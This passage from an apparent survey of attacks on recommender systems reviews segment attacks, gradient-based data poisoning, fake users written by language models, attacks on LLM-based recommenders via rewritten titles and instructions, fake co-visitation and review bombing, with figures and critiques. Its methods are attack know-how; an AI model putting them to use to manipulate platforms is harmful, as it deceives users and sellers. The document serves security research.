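Mean absolute error rose by at most 0.023 in any experiment, even when target films took more than a quarter of the places in users' lists. One reason is that the target films had a small share of all ratings. Another is that the measure only covers predictions for films that a user has rated. The 22 films and 7,463 users make about 164,000 pairs, and only about 10,000 of these had a rating. The other 94% don't affect the measured error, but they determine the recommendations, because a recommender suggests films that the user has not rated.

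Under user-user filtering, films with fewer ratings were easier to promote into the top 40. New releases are at particular risk because they start with few ratings and their makers have the most to gain from early attention. A long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were already doing this, but Lam and Riedl found no signs of it when they searched the site's data.

### The segment attack on item-item filtering

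Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-item filtering. In 2005, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues argued in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that attackers might only need a different kind of attack against it. An attacker can write a fake user's entire profile, but can only add to real users' existing ratings of an item. To succeed, the attacker must add ratings that follow the same pattern for the target item as for items that the intended audience likes.

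The usual similarity measure for item-item filtering, adjusted cosine, makes this possible:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\sum_u (r_{u,i} - \bar r_u)(r_{u,j} - \bar r_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{u,i} - \bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_u (r_{u,j} - \bar r_u)^2}}$$

Two items become more similar when the same users rate both above, or both below, their own averages. Suppose a segment profile gives five stars to the target and three horror films, and one star to 12 filler films. Its average is 2, so the target and the horror films are each 3 points above average, and the filler films are 1 point below. The profile adds 3 × 3 = 9 to the numerator of the similarity score for the target and each horror film, and 3 × (−1) = −3 for the target and each filler film. The target becomes more similar to the horror films and less similar to the filler films. In an average attack, the other ratings fall on both sides of the profile's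 average, so the products largely cancel out.

Burke and colleagues illustrate the principle with a table of eight readers. The similarity between the target book and the favourite book of one reader, Alice, rises from −0.78 to 0.77 after an attacker adds five fake profiles that rate both books highly and vary their ratings of books she dislikes. It is difficult for a segment attack to also demote the target's rivals, as Burke and colleagues had hoped it could, because fans of a genre like those rivals, and profiles that rate them poorly no longer resemble the fans.

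Mobasher and colleagues tested the segment attack on MovieLens 100K, a set of 100,000 ratings by 943 users. They defined horror fans as users who had given four or five stars to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. They promoted 50 other films, one at a time, and averaged the results. Average and bandwagon attacks on item-item filtering had left the hit ratio below 3%, even with lists of 50 films. Among horror fans, the segment attack produced a much higher hit ratio with fake accounts equal to only 1% of users. A test with Harrison Ford films confirmed the result.

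In a later comparison on the same data, Williams and colleagues found that about ten fake profiles raised item-item predictions for horror fans by 0.6 stars, but the average effect across all users was unremarkable. Mobasher and colleagues found that the effect grew with the number of the five films a user liked, and was already strong for users who liked two.

These figures are close to the best an attacker could achieve with such rules, because Williams and colleagues chose the filler size that gave the largest shift for each attack and recommender. User-user filtering was easier to attack, even with segment profiles. The experiments are therefore consistent with Lam and Riedl's comparison of the two methods, but they show that item-item filtering protects users poorly when the attacker needs to reach only a particular group.

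### What carries over to current recommenders

Many current systems learn from clicks, plays and purchases, which have no rating scale. In these systems, an attacker can choose only which items a fake account interacts with. The choice of selected items still matters, but most of the difference between a random and an average attack disappears, and the attacker can no longer give the filler items in a segment profile the lowest rating.

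Simple rules have much smaller effects on recommenders that use matrix factorisation, its neural successors or graphs than on user-user filtering. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to promote unpopular items on twenty combinations of recommender and data set, ten of them with graph-based recommenders. One of these recommenders was LightGCN, a widely used model that treats users and items as a linked network. On MovieLens 100K, its top ten included the target for 0.24% of users without an attack, 0.50% after the random attack and 0.67% after the bandwagon attack. Across all the recommenders and data sets, the bandwagon attack multiplied the share of users who were recommended the target by about three to six, but that share never reached 1%.

 

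*Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (2021) found similar results in earlier tests on a form of matrix factorisation that learns to rank items. With fake accounts equal to 1% of users, the random, average and bandwagon attacks all had a hit ratio of zero. At 5%, they reached 1.02%, 1.22% and 0.65%, while an attack that chose its profiles by optimisation reached 39.54%. The bandwagon attack did worse than the random one at 5%, so its advantage in Nguyen and colleagues' tests may not be general.

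The results are weak partly because the fake ratings also boost the selected and filler items. If the attacker chooses these items badly, they can push the target out of the recommendation lists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) adds that most simple rules cannot adjust a profile towards the attacker's goal.

The principle behind the segment attack has stayed more relevant than the original method. Taobao still uses item-item similarity to help produce its shortlists, and Mao and colleagues promote a target item by pairing it with one that is easier to recommend, using fake accounts equal to 0.05–0.1% of users. Neither fact shows that the 2005 attack would work on a large live platform.

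Burke and colleagues also suggested that hybrid recommenders, which combine ratings with other information, would be harder to attack. *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (2020) found that hybrids were generally more robust than traditional collaborative filtering under random, average and hate attacks. But it measured robustness by the accuracy of predicted ratings over a whole test set. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, such accuracy measures barely changed even as target films filled the recommendation lists.

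## Fake profiles designed by optimisation and by language models

A simple rule produces the same kind of fake profile whichever recommender will train on it. An attacker with some of the platform's data can instead train a stand-in recommender on real and fake profiles together, check how far the target item rises, adjust the fake profiles and repeat. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, call gradient-based versions of this approach the predominant kind of attack in research. More recently, researchers have also used language models to write fake profiles, which requires less data about the platform.

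### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Fake profiles affect recommendations only through training. To judge a set of profiles, the attacker has to work out what recommender would result from training on them, and then how that recommender would rank the target. This gives the problem two levels:

$$\min_{\hat X}\ L_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(\hat X)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\hat X) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{rec}}(X, \hat X;\, \theta)$$

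The inner level, on the right, is ordinary training. It finds the parameters $\theta$, such as user and item factors, that best fit the real data $X$ and the fake data $\hat X$. The outer level changes $\hat X$ to reduce the attacker's loss, within limits on the number of accounts and the number of items per account.

For a promotion attack, a common choice of loss is

$$L_{\text{atk}} = -\sum_{u} \log \frac{e^{\hat r_{ut}}}{\sum_{j} e^{\hat r_{uj}}}$$

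where $\hat r_{ut}$ is the predicted score of the target $t$ for real user $u$, and $j$ runs over all items. The fraction measures how much the target stands out from the rest of the catalogue. If it rises from 1% to 10% for one user, that user's contribution to the loss falls from 4.6 to 2.3. Other items' scores are in the denominator, so a profile that boosts its filler items as much as the target gains little.

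Finding the exact optimal set of fake profiles is infeasible, partly because the choices are discrete (a fake account either clicked on an item or did not). In Xie and colleagues' tests on MovieLens, 60 fake accounts each pick up to 38 of 3,232 films, which allows more than $10^{4000}$ combinations. The search also takes too much computation because the recommender must be retrained after every change to the fake data.

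Gradient-based attacks get around the first obstacle by temporarily letting each entry in a fake profile take any value. They compute how a small change in each entry would affect the attacker's loss, then move all the entries a step in the direction that lowers it. Xie and colleagues then set the 38 highest entries in each profile to 1 and the rest to 0. Star ratings need a similar method because rounding to whole stars has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives the attacker no direction to follow.

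### Three ways to approximate a solution

Bo Li, Yining Wang and colleagues applied this idea to matrix factorisation in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016). Their method relies on a property of finished training, which is that no small change to the factors can improve the fit. If the user factors $p_u$ are held fixed and the bias terms left out, this condition determines an item's factors:

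$$q_i = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_u p_u p_u^{T}\Big)^{-1} \sum_u r_{ui}\, p_u$$

The sums cover everyone who rated item $i$, including fake accounts. The effect of changing the rating given by fake account $f$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial r_{fi}} = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_u p_u p_u^{T}\Big)^{-1} p_f$$

Suppose there is only one factor, every user's value for it is 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. If four real users and one fake account rated the item, an extra star from the fake account raises the item's predicted rating for every user by 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17 stars. With 99 real ratings, the effect is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01 stars. With more factors, the direction of $p_f$ also matters, because the extra star raises predictions more for users whose tastes resemble the fake account's. A matching formula shows how $p_f$ depends on the filler ratings. An attacker can combine the two formulas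 to choose filler items that give the fake account the tastes of the intended audience.

Influence functions extend this reasoning to other models. They estimate how adding a piece of data $z$ would change some output $f$ of a trained model, without training it again:

$$\Delta f \approx -\nabla_\theta f^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the model's error on the new data, and its gradient shows how that error changes with the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error, which measures how strongly the existing data limit the change in parameters. $\nabla_\theta f$ converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the output, such as the target's score. Fang, Gong and Liu built an attack on this estimate in 2020. The estimate is reliable only for small changes to a model trained to a minimum of its error, and calculating with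 $H$ takes a lot of computation when there are millions of parameters.

The third approach trains a neural network to produce the profiles. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) describes one such system, Leg-UP, a generative adversarial network. Its generator compresses and reconstructs a sample of real profiles, then converts the result to whole stars using cut-points that it learns for each user. A piecewise-linear function stands in for the rounding step so that gradients can pass through it. Training alternates between two phases. In one, a second network learns to distinguish real profiles from generated ones, and the generator adjusts to make this harder. In the other, the generator adjusts to raise the target's score in a simulated recommender, which still requires the two-level calculation.

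Generative training can be unstable. Wang and Du observed that the fake profiles were usually best after the first few rounds and then got worse. Their own version adds user attributes such as age, gender and occupation, because some recommenders use these and a fake account without them would be less effective and easier to notice. They copy the attributes from real users because generating them would take too much computation.

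They also tested a way to avoid retraining the simulated recommender from scratch for each batch of fake profiles. They froze it and simulated a few further training steps, which gave comparable results with much less computation. Computation is no longer a serious obstacle for small data sets in any case. One of the attacks that Xie and colleagues timed took under eight minutes on MovieLens with a single graphics processor.

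### Surrogates and transfer

An outsider cannot compute gradients through a platform's private model, so all these methods use a surrogate model. The usual surrogate is weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF), the method Hu and colleagues used for television viewing. The attacker hopes that profiles designed against the surrogate will transfer, meaning they will also work on the platform's actual recommender.

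Xie and colleagues tested whether fake profiles designed against one recommender also work on others. They used RevAdv, a 2020 attack by Tang, Wen and Wang that computes the gradient through training more accurately than earlier methods. They designed the profiles against WRMF, then trained several recommenders on the poisoned data. Compared with no attack, the share of users with a target item in their top ten rose by 32% when the platform also used WRMF. It rose by 22% for LightGCN, a graph-based model, and by 16% for BPR, a form of matrix factorisation that learns which of two items a user prefers. Some of the fake clicks had exploited details of WRMF, which made them less effective against the other models.

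When Xie and colleagues designed the profiles against LightGCN, a more complex surrogate, the attack on LightGCN became stronger, but the attacks on WRMF and BPR became weaker.

Their own method, SharpAP, looks for fake profiles that still work when the recommender differs slightly from the surrogate. It adds a third level between the other two:

$$\min_{\hat X}\ \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ L_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(\hat X) + \Delta\big)$$

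In each round, the method trains the surrogate on the current data. It then shifts the surrogate's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$, in the direction that harms the attack most, and improves the fake profiles against this shifted model. Shifting the parameters adds about 5% to the running time.

A theoretical argument supports the method. If the platform's parameters $\theta^v$ lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the surrogate's, and the attack loss is smooth with constant $K$, then

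$$L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^v) \le L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*)\| + \tfrac{K}{2}\varepsilon^2$$

Earlier attacks reduce only the first term on the right. SharpAP also reduces the second, which is large when the attack depends on the surrogate's exact parameters. The weak point is the assumption that the recommenders' parameters are close together. Xie and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on the same data should end up with similar factors, but rotating all the user and item factors together moves the parameters a long way without changing any prediction. Two recommenders can therefore make identical predictions and still be far apart by this measure, so the evidence for SharpAP has to come from experiments.

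The table shows their results on MovieLens, with fake accounts equal to 1% of users and WRMF as the surrogate. Each figure is the share of real users who had at least one of five target films in their top 20, averaged over ten runs. SGL and SimGCL are graph-based recommenders with an extra training task.

| Platform's recommender | No attack | Random rule | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
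| WRMF | 6.1% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| BPR | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| LightGCN | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| SGL | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| SimGCL | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

SharpAP helped most where the platform's model differed from the surrogate. Compared with RevAdv alone, it produced gains of 30% on BPR and 5% on WRMF. The gains of 48% and 27% that Xie and colleagues highlight are relative to no attack. On BPR, RevAdv alone had an effect of 0.4 percentage points, which is about as large as the variation between runs. Adding SharpAP brought the total effect to 1.4 points. SharpAP also improved four other attacks, on this data set and two larger ones.

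Unpopular targets remained hard to promote. On BPR, the share of users who saw the target rose from 0.29% to 0.48% for unpopular targets and from 4.7% to 7.6% for popular ones. Lam and Riedl found the opposite with nearest-neighbour models, where films with few ratings were easier to push into the top 40. The difference may come from how the models treat missing ratings. A nearest-neighbour prediction uses only people who have rated the film, so a few fake ratings can determine it. WRMF counts each missing rating as weak evidence of no interest, and an obscure film has thousands of missing ratings.

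### Promoting one item through another

Mao and colleagues' attack, IndirectAD, addresses the difficulty of distant targets by using a trigger item, which is easier to recommend to the intended audience than the target is. The fake accounts promote the trigger and also interact with the target, so the recommender learns to associate the two. If the target is an obscure craft book and the audience reads detective novels, the trigger might be a detective novel that is close to entering many readers' recommendation lists. The term "trigger" comes from backdoor attacks, but here it means an ordinary item in the catalogue.

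To find the trigger, the attacker simulates one step of promoting each candidate on the surrogate, and picks the one for which the loss falls furthest. Searching all 20,679 items in a set of Amazon book reviews took about 3.4 hours. Searching only the 500 most popular took about eight minutes and kept 95% of the effect. The attacker then optimises the fake profiles for a weighted sum of two losses:

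$$L = \alpha L_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{trigger}}$$

Mao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, and other values between 0.1 and 0.9 worked about equally well.

The surrogate was WRMF, and the attacker had data on half of each data set's users. The recommenders under attack were WRMF and two autoencoders, all trained on the full data. Autoencoders are neural networks that learn to reconstruct a table of interactions from a compressed version. The data sets were Amazon reviews of books, Amazon reviews of arts and crafts, games on Steam, and MovieLens 1M. The table shows how the share of the intended audience with the target in their top 20 changed at a poisoning ratio of 0.05%.

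| Data set | Fake accounts | WRMF | Item-based autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 5 | 0 → 0.38% | 0 → 0.10% | 0 → 0.48% |
| Amazon arts | 4 | 0.013% → 0.029% | 0.017% → 0.021% | 0.076% → 0.168% |
| Steam | 7 | 0 → 0.83% | 0 → 0.24% | 0 → 0.12% |
| MovieLens 1M | 1 | 5.8% → 6.2% | 5.6% → 6.0% | 7.0% → 7.2% |

RevAdv, which promotes the target directly, had almost no effect with the same budget. The comparison supports the idea of a bridge, but the absolute numbers are tiny. All the figures for Amazon books are multiples of 0.0952%, which is one person in 1,050. If the audience was that size, five fake accounts got the book recommended to between one and five people, depending on the recommender.

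The gains from the single fake account on MovieLens are between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, which is too close to chance to be strong evidence. Mao and colleagues measured the level without an attack twice, once for each budget they tested, and those two measurements differ by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

IndirectAD also needs an audience with something in common. The Amazon books figures are for a cluster of similar readers. The share for WRMF fell from 0.38% to 0.01% when the audience was a random third of all users instead. Doubling the budget to 0.1%, or ten accounts, raised the cluster's figure to 1.1%. The segment attack on item-item filtering also worked better on similar users than on a broad audience.

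### Fake users written by language models

An average attack needs the average rating of each filler item, and Leg-UP needs a supply of real profiles. A language model already contains general knowledge of what products are like and who buys them. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, Agent4SR, that uses this knowledge in place of the platform's data and starts with little more than the target item's title and category.

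The language model first describes the target item and infers what sort of person would like it, including their age, occupation, interests and reviewing habits. For a 32-inch curved display, for example, the prompt includes gaming, office work and watching television. In response to a second prompt, the model checks whether a person with this profile would prefer the item, and writes a new profile if not. It then picks a varied subset of the profiles, because near-identical fake users would be easy to notice.

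Each simulated user then rates and reviews filler items. Before each new opinion, the program retrieves the user's most recent ratings and reviews, along with those for the most similar items, so that a user who complained about one noisy keyboard does not praise the next one without reason. The earlier rules drew every filler rating independently, so their profiles lacked this consistency.

Agent4SR uses its reviews to influence the recommender as well as to camouflage the fake profiles. Some recommenders learn about users and items partly from review text, so Agent4SR mentions features of the target in reviews of unrelated filler items. This spreads those features more widely through the text the recommender learns from. An earlier attack, R-Trojan, also generated reviews, but Gu and colleagues point out that it had to train on the platform's rating table and that its reviews had no explicit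 attack goal.

In experiments, Agent4SR outperformed other low-knowledge attacks on recommenders that use ratings alone and on those that also use reviews, and detection algorithms had difficulty separating its simulated users from real ones. It was compared with attacks that had equally little knowledge, so the results do not show that plausible behaviour can match optimisation against a good surrogate. The simulated users get no feedback on whether their choices are changing the target item's ranking. The method may also work best for well-known kinds of product, since a language model has less information to use for an obscure item with an uninformative title.

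### Recommenders that read text and images

Whoever writes an item's description, usually the seller on a marketplace, can influence a recommender that takes it as input. Rewording a title requires no fake accounts, and it counts as data poisoning only if the platform trains on the new title.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that put a user's history into a prompt and have a language model predict the next item. Platforms keep the wording of the prompt secret, and earlier attacks often assumed access to the prompt or the model. In this attack, a language model proposes candidate instructions based on histories the attacker can observe. The attacker scores each instruction by how well a surrogate model using it predicts users' real next choices, combines the best two, makes random changes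 to other good candidates, and repeats the process until the best score stops improving.

To train the surrogate, the attacker also alters some of the observed histories, such as by swapping or deleting items, and records what the platform's model recommends for each altered version. After training it, the attacker rewrites the target's title to follow patterns common in popular titles, while limiting the change in meaning, and adds fake histories that include the target. Zhao and colleagues found that this combination raised the exposure of unpopular items more than competing attacks did. Recording the recommendations may be difficult on a live site, because a shop shows recommendations for an altered history only to an account that has that history.

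Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *VENOMREC*, attack recommenders that combine text with pictures. They argue that such systems have some natural protection, because if an attacker alters only the description or only the picture, the other still indicates what the item is. Their attack changes both together so that they are consistent with each other.

The attacker in this study does not know the recommender's parameters, but does know which public models it is built on. These are CLIP, which turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, and the language model T5. The attacker takes best-sellers in the target's category, computes a combined text-and-picture representation for each, and averages them. This average, $z^*$, is where the attacker wants the target to end up. The loss is

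$$L = 1 - \cos\big(\phi(\text{text}, \text{picture}),\, z^*\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the stand-in model that produces the combined representation. The loss is zero when the target's representation points in exactly the same direction as the best-sellers' average.

The attack then finds the words and the regions of the picture that most affect how the model combines text and image. It adjusts the picture slightly, replaces words where this brings the item closer to $z^*$, and rejects replacements that no longer fit the picture. It then recalculates which words and regions matter, and repeats the process. The attacker adds the altered reviews and pictures to the histories of accounts they control, and the platform fine-tunes its recommender on the resulting data.

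The main tests used three sets of Amazon reviews and VIP5, a multimodal recommender built on T5. The attacker controlled 0.1% of users. The target items came from the least popular fifth of the catalogue, and none were in any user's top 20 before the attack.

| | Clothing | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 39,387 | 35,598 | 19,412 |
| Accounts under the attacker's control | about 39 | about 36 | about 19 |
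| Target in top 20, best of ten other attacks | 13.3% | 16.5% | 32.0% |
| Target in top 20, VENOMREC | 71.7% | 58.4% | 86.7% |
| Target in top 5, VENOMREC | 11.6% | 8.5% | 40.7% |
| Recommender's ordinary hit ratio, before and after | 34.2% → 33.8% | 37.7% → 35.7% | 34.6% → 32.0% |

A second test condition, in which the model had less interaction history, gave similar top-20 shares of 73%, 58% and 88%. Guan and colleagues also varied the budget on the clothing data. The target reached the top five for about 3% of people with a budget of 0.05% of users, and for 85% with a budget of 0.7%.

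They then added the parts of the attack one at a time. With fake interactions alone, 26.7% of clothing users had the target in their top 20. Altering the picture raised this to 41.7%, and also altering the text, independently of the picture, raised it to 56.2%. Coordinating the two alterations raised it to 71.7%. This supports the argument that agreement between text and picture matters, although fake interactions and uncoordinated changes account for most of the effect.

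These percentages are far higher than those in the other studies, and the test may explain part of the difference. An ordinary hit ratio of 34% is implausibly high for a model choosing 20 items from a sparse catalogue of 23,033, which suggests that VIP5 ranked a short list of candidates for each user. If the target was always on that list, it had far fewer competitors than on a shopping site. The attack also adjusts the numerical features that CLIP extracts from a picture. A real user can upload only a picture, and would have to find one that produces the adjusted features.

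### How realistic the attacks are

The optimised attacks assume that the attacker has a great deal of data. Xie and colleagues give the attacker every real interaction in the data set, and Mao and colleagues give the attacker data on half of the users. Research data sets can supply this for some platforms, though they may be years old. For other platforms, the attacker would have to crawl the site, using a program to collect reviews and ratings page by page while the site tries to block it.

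Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, simulated crawling on seven public data sets. In the simulation, each user's page linked to the items the user had rated, and each item's page linked to the users who had rated it. Visiting the best-connected pages first worked well, and on the small data sets it usually uncovered more than 60% of the network from a small share of the pages. The crawled data also revealed a lot about users' tastes. The overlap between each user's most similar users in the crawled data and in the full data reached 65% on a medium-sized data set and 90% on a small one.

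Crawled data was rarely enough for a successful attack. The simulated attacker visited 0.5% of the pages, built profiles using the random, average and bandwagon rules or by copying real users, and added fake accounts equal to 5% of users to a nearest-neighbour recommender. The attacks generally succeeded on FilmTrust, a small and fairly dense data set with 1,507 users and 2,071 films, but none succeeded on BookCrossing, which had 1,891 users and 17,631 books. Every attack based on crawled data failed on the larger data sets. In Aiolli and colleagues' tests, the target item's predicted rating rose by about one star, but in most cases this did not bring it into the top ten.

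The crawling study tested simple rules against an old kind of recommender, so it does not show that an optimised attack would fail with the same data. An optimised attack might use the crawled profiles more efficiently, and RAPU, one of the attacks that Xie and colleagues tested, was designed for incomplete data. But the budget in the crawling study was 100 times as large as in Mao and colleagues' smallest attacks, and the simple attacks still failed on the data sets that most resemble a large shop.

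The size of the catalogue also matters for optimised attacks. The largest data set Xie and colleagues tested was a collection of Amazon book reviews with 52,643 users and 91,599 books. A 1% budget there is about 526 fake accounts. The attack with the largest gain raised the share of users with a target book in their top 20 from 0.16% to 0.25%. Across the whole user base, that would be about 48 more people, or one for every 11 fake accounts. On MovieLens, which has 3,232 films, 60 fake accounts using RevAdv with SharpAP gained about 84 people when the recommender was BPR.

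Preparing these data sets also removes cases that an attacker might care about, such as newly launched products with few interactions. Xie and colleagues drop users and items with fewer than 10 or 15 interactions from their two larger sets, and Mao and colleagues drop those with fewer than five.

Mao and colleagues caution that their results are not direct evidence about commercial platforms, which may also check whether the timing of an account's activity is plausible. The offline tests attacked one recommender at a time, but on a large platform a target item must usually pass retrieval and each stage of ranking before anyone sees it.

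## Coordinated votes, clicks and complaints

A fake profile has to resemble a real user's history because many recommenders ignore an account that has nothing in common with anyone else. Platforms also rely on simpler signals, such as the number of views, the average star rating or the number of complaints. Feedback flooding exploits the fact that each account usually counts equally towards these signals, whatever else it has done.

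In a coordinated campaign, many accounts send a platform the same signal, such as the same star rating for an app, often within a few days. The platform's software treats the volume as evidence about the item, so many plays count as popularity and many complaints count as a warning. The item's ranking then changes, and genuine users see it more or less often. Their honest feedback reflects the altered ranking, so the effect can outlast the campaign.

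Suppose an app has 10,000 ratings averaging 4.5 stars. If 3,000 accounts then each give it one star, the average falls to 3.7. These accounts don't need to have rated anything else.

The accounts can also be real. Some belong to volunteers, such as the fan clubs and protesters described earlier, whose motives may be strategic, malicious or mixed. Others belong to people who are paid to take part. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites research that put the cost of hiring 100 real users to interact with a chosen profile at $0.80 to $3.00.

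### Fake co-visitation

Shops and video sites often show a list with a heading such as "people who viewed this also viewed". Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, a paper from 2017, worked out how to manipulate such lists by making two items appear to attract the same visitors. The site counts the visits to each item, $w_i$, and the number of times people visited items $i$ and $j$ together, $w_{ij}$, for instance in one browser session. The similarity of the two items is

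$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i, w_j)}$$

where $f$ corrects for popularity, since people will often view two very popular items together by chance. In YouTube's published method, $f$ was $w_i w_j$. Amazon's amounted to $\sqrt{w_i w_j}$.

The choice of $f$ strongly affects how many fake co-visits an attacker needs. Suppose the last video on a page's list has 5,000 views, 500 of them shared with the page's video. The attacker's target has 100 views, none of them shared. Every candidate is compared with the same video, so only $w_{ij}$ and $w_j$ affect their order. With YouTube's formula, the score to beat is 500/5,000 = 0.1, and 12 fake co-visits are enough (12/112 ≈ 0.107). With Amazon's, the score to beat is 500/√5,000 ≈ 7.07, and the attacker needs 101. A stronger correction for popularity makes obscure items easier to promote. YouTube limited this problem by excluding videos with very few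 views, although fake visits can also help a video past that minimum.

An attacker with a limited number of fake visits must choose which pages to target and how many visits to send to each. Yang and colleagues solved this as a linear optimisation problem. Public view counts make the calculation easier because the attacker can get $w_j$ from them.

Yang and colleagues tested their attack on YouTube, using a single computer to promote 20 videos in three weeks. On average, each promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which had more than 600,000 views between them. That is roughly 3,000 views per video, so the typical one was not popular. The total also doesn't show how many people watched the promoted videos as a result. As a defence, Yang and colleagues suggested showing a range instead of an exact view count, which weakened the attack considerably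 in tests on synthetic data.

Something similar may have happened at Amazon years earlier. In December 2002, the page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the Christian televangelist Pat Robertson, listed a sex manual for men among the items its customers had also shopped for. *Just How Personal Can You Get?*, a blog post dated 7 December 2002, credits the news site The Register with spotting the pairing. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, Amazon removed the link and said its investigation had ruled out "hundreds of customers going to the same items".

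Amazon's statement suggests that a small number of visits created the link, but it does not establish who made them or why. Customers' own suggestions, in a separate section of the page, also linked to the manual. This makes a deliberate prank more likely, though some of those suggestions may have been made after the publicity.

### Artificial streams

A play on a music service can earn a royalty, and it is also implicit feedback for the recommender. Someone who generates artificial streams to collect royalties may therefore distort recommendations without intending to.

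Deezer receives nearly 90,000 tracks made entirely by AI each day, more than half of all new deliveries on peak days, according to its October press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of the streams they received in 2025 were fraudulent.

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), a release from July, reports that 8% of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks had 1–3% of streams in that year too, their fraudulent streams made up at most about 2.6% of all streams, or a third of the total fraud. Most fraudulent streams would then have gone to other music. All these figures rely on Deezer's own detection systems, so they leave out any fraud those systems missed.

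Deezer excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments, but this does not by itself remove them from the listening data that a recommender learns from. Deezer separately keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, whether or not their streams are fraudulent, and had excluded more than 42 million by August 2026. Artificial plays therefore cannot get these tracks recommended to more listeners, as long as Deezer identifies them. It estimates that its detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks, which would be about 180 a day at the current rate. In July, Deezer announced that it would take down AI tracks used for streaming fraud.

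### Review bombing

Review bombing is when many people give an item bad reviews within a short time, often over a dispute that has little to do with the item's quality. De Toni and colleagues mention campaigns on Steam in which people targeted games after public controversies or to protest the platform's policies.

In 2017, according to Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN news app in an attempt to lower its ranking in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, does not report how far the ranking fell or how either store responded.

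Bursztein generally advises platforms not to link feedback directly to penalties. A platform should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and then combine it with other evidence. It should also be careful about whom it blames, because Bursztein describes many cases in which attackers boosted legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get innocent users penalised. If a platform punished everyone who received fake likes, attackers could harm innocent users by sending them fake likes.

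### When ranking amplifies a few false reviews

Review bombing relies on many reviewers, but one may be enough to distort the ranking of items with few ratings. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a site with 50 items of differing quality. Each item began with 0, 2, 5 or 10 honest reviews. A malicious reviewer gave two ratings, five stars to the worst item and one star to the best.

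Other users then arrived one at a time, chose an item and rated it honestly, with some random error. They were more likely to choose items with high displayed averages, according to the rule

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta a_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta a_j}}$$

where $a_i$ is the item's displayed average and $\beta$ determines how closely users follow the averages. Fujisaki and Yang tested values from 1.5 to 4. If the rule uses stars directly, users choose a four-star item about 4.5 times as often as a three-star item at the lower value, and about 55 times as often at the higher one.

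The attack increased the overall error in the ratings most when the items had no earlier reviews. With two reviews per item the effect was much smaller, and with five or ten it almost disappeared. Much of this follows from how averages work. If an item that deserves two stars receives one false five-star rating, its average is 5.0 with no other ratings, 3.0 with two honest two-star ratings, and about 2.3 with ten.

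Fujisaki and Yang report, without giving figures, that a reviewer who rated many items did less damage than one who gave only two ratings. They explain that rating many items makes the items' average ratings more alike, so popularity ranking has smaller differences to amplify.

The simulation also included contrarian users, who prefer items with low averages. Raising their share from zero to 10% achieved most of the possible reduction in error, and a further increase to 50% added much less. Contrarians mainly stopped the worst item from rising and were less able to restore the best item once it had fallen.

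Fujisaki and Yang interpret this as resistance to an inflated score. Another possible reason is that contrarians correct the score. After one or two honest ratings lower the bad item's average, users who follow popularity move on, while contrarians keep rating it and bring the average closer to what the item deserves.

In this model, the displayed average influences only which item people choose, and everyone except the attacker rates honestly. Real ratings may be less independent. Fujisaki and Yang cite a 2013 randomised experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor in which tiny manipulations of early ratings had large effects on later ones, so amplification could be stronger on a real site than in the simulation.

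*CoSimRec* (2026) simulated a similar feedback loop with news, film and music data. Coordinated content gained exposure in all three, even though neither the ranker nor the simulated users had information about which items were suspect. The gain was smaller when the ranker had this information. *CoSimRec* cautions that exposure measures attention, and people who see coordinated content may not believe or endorse it.

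Fujisaki and Yang suggest that sites delay popularity rankings, or give them less weight, until an item has enough honest reviews. In their model, five were enough against a single attacker. A site that expected 50 coordinated accounts would need many more, and new items would take longer to get attention.

### False reports to a spam filter

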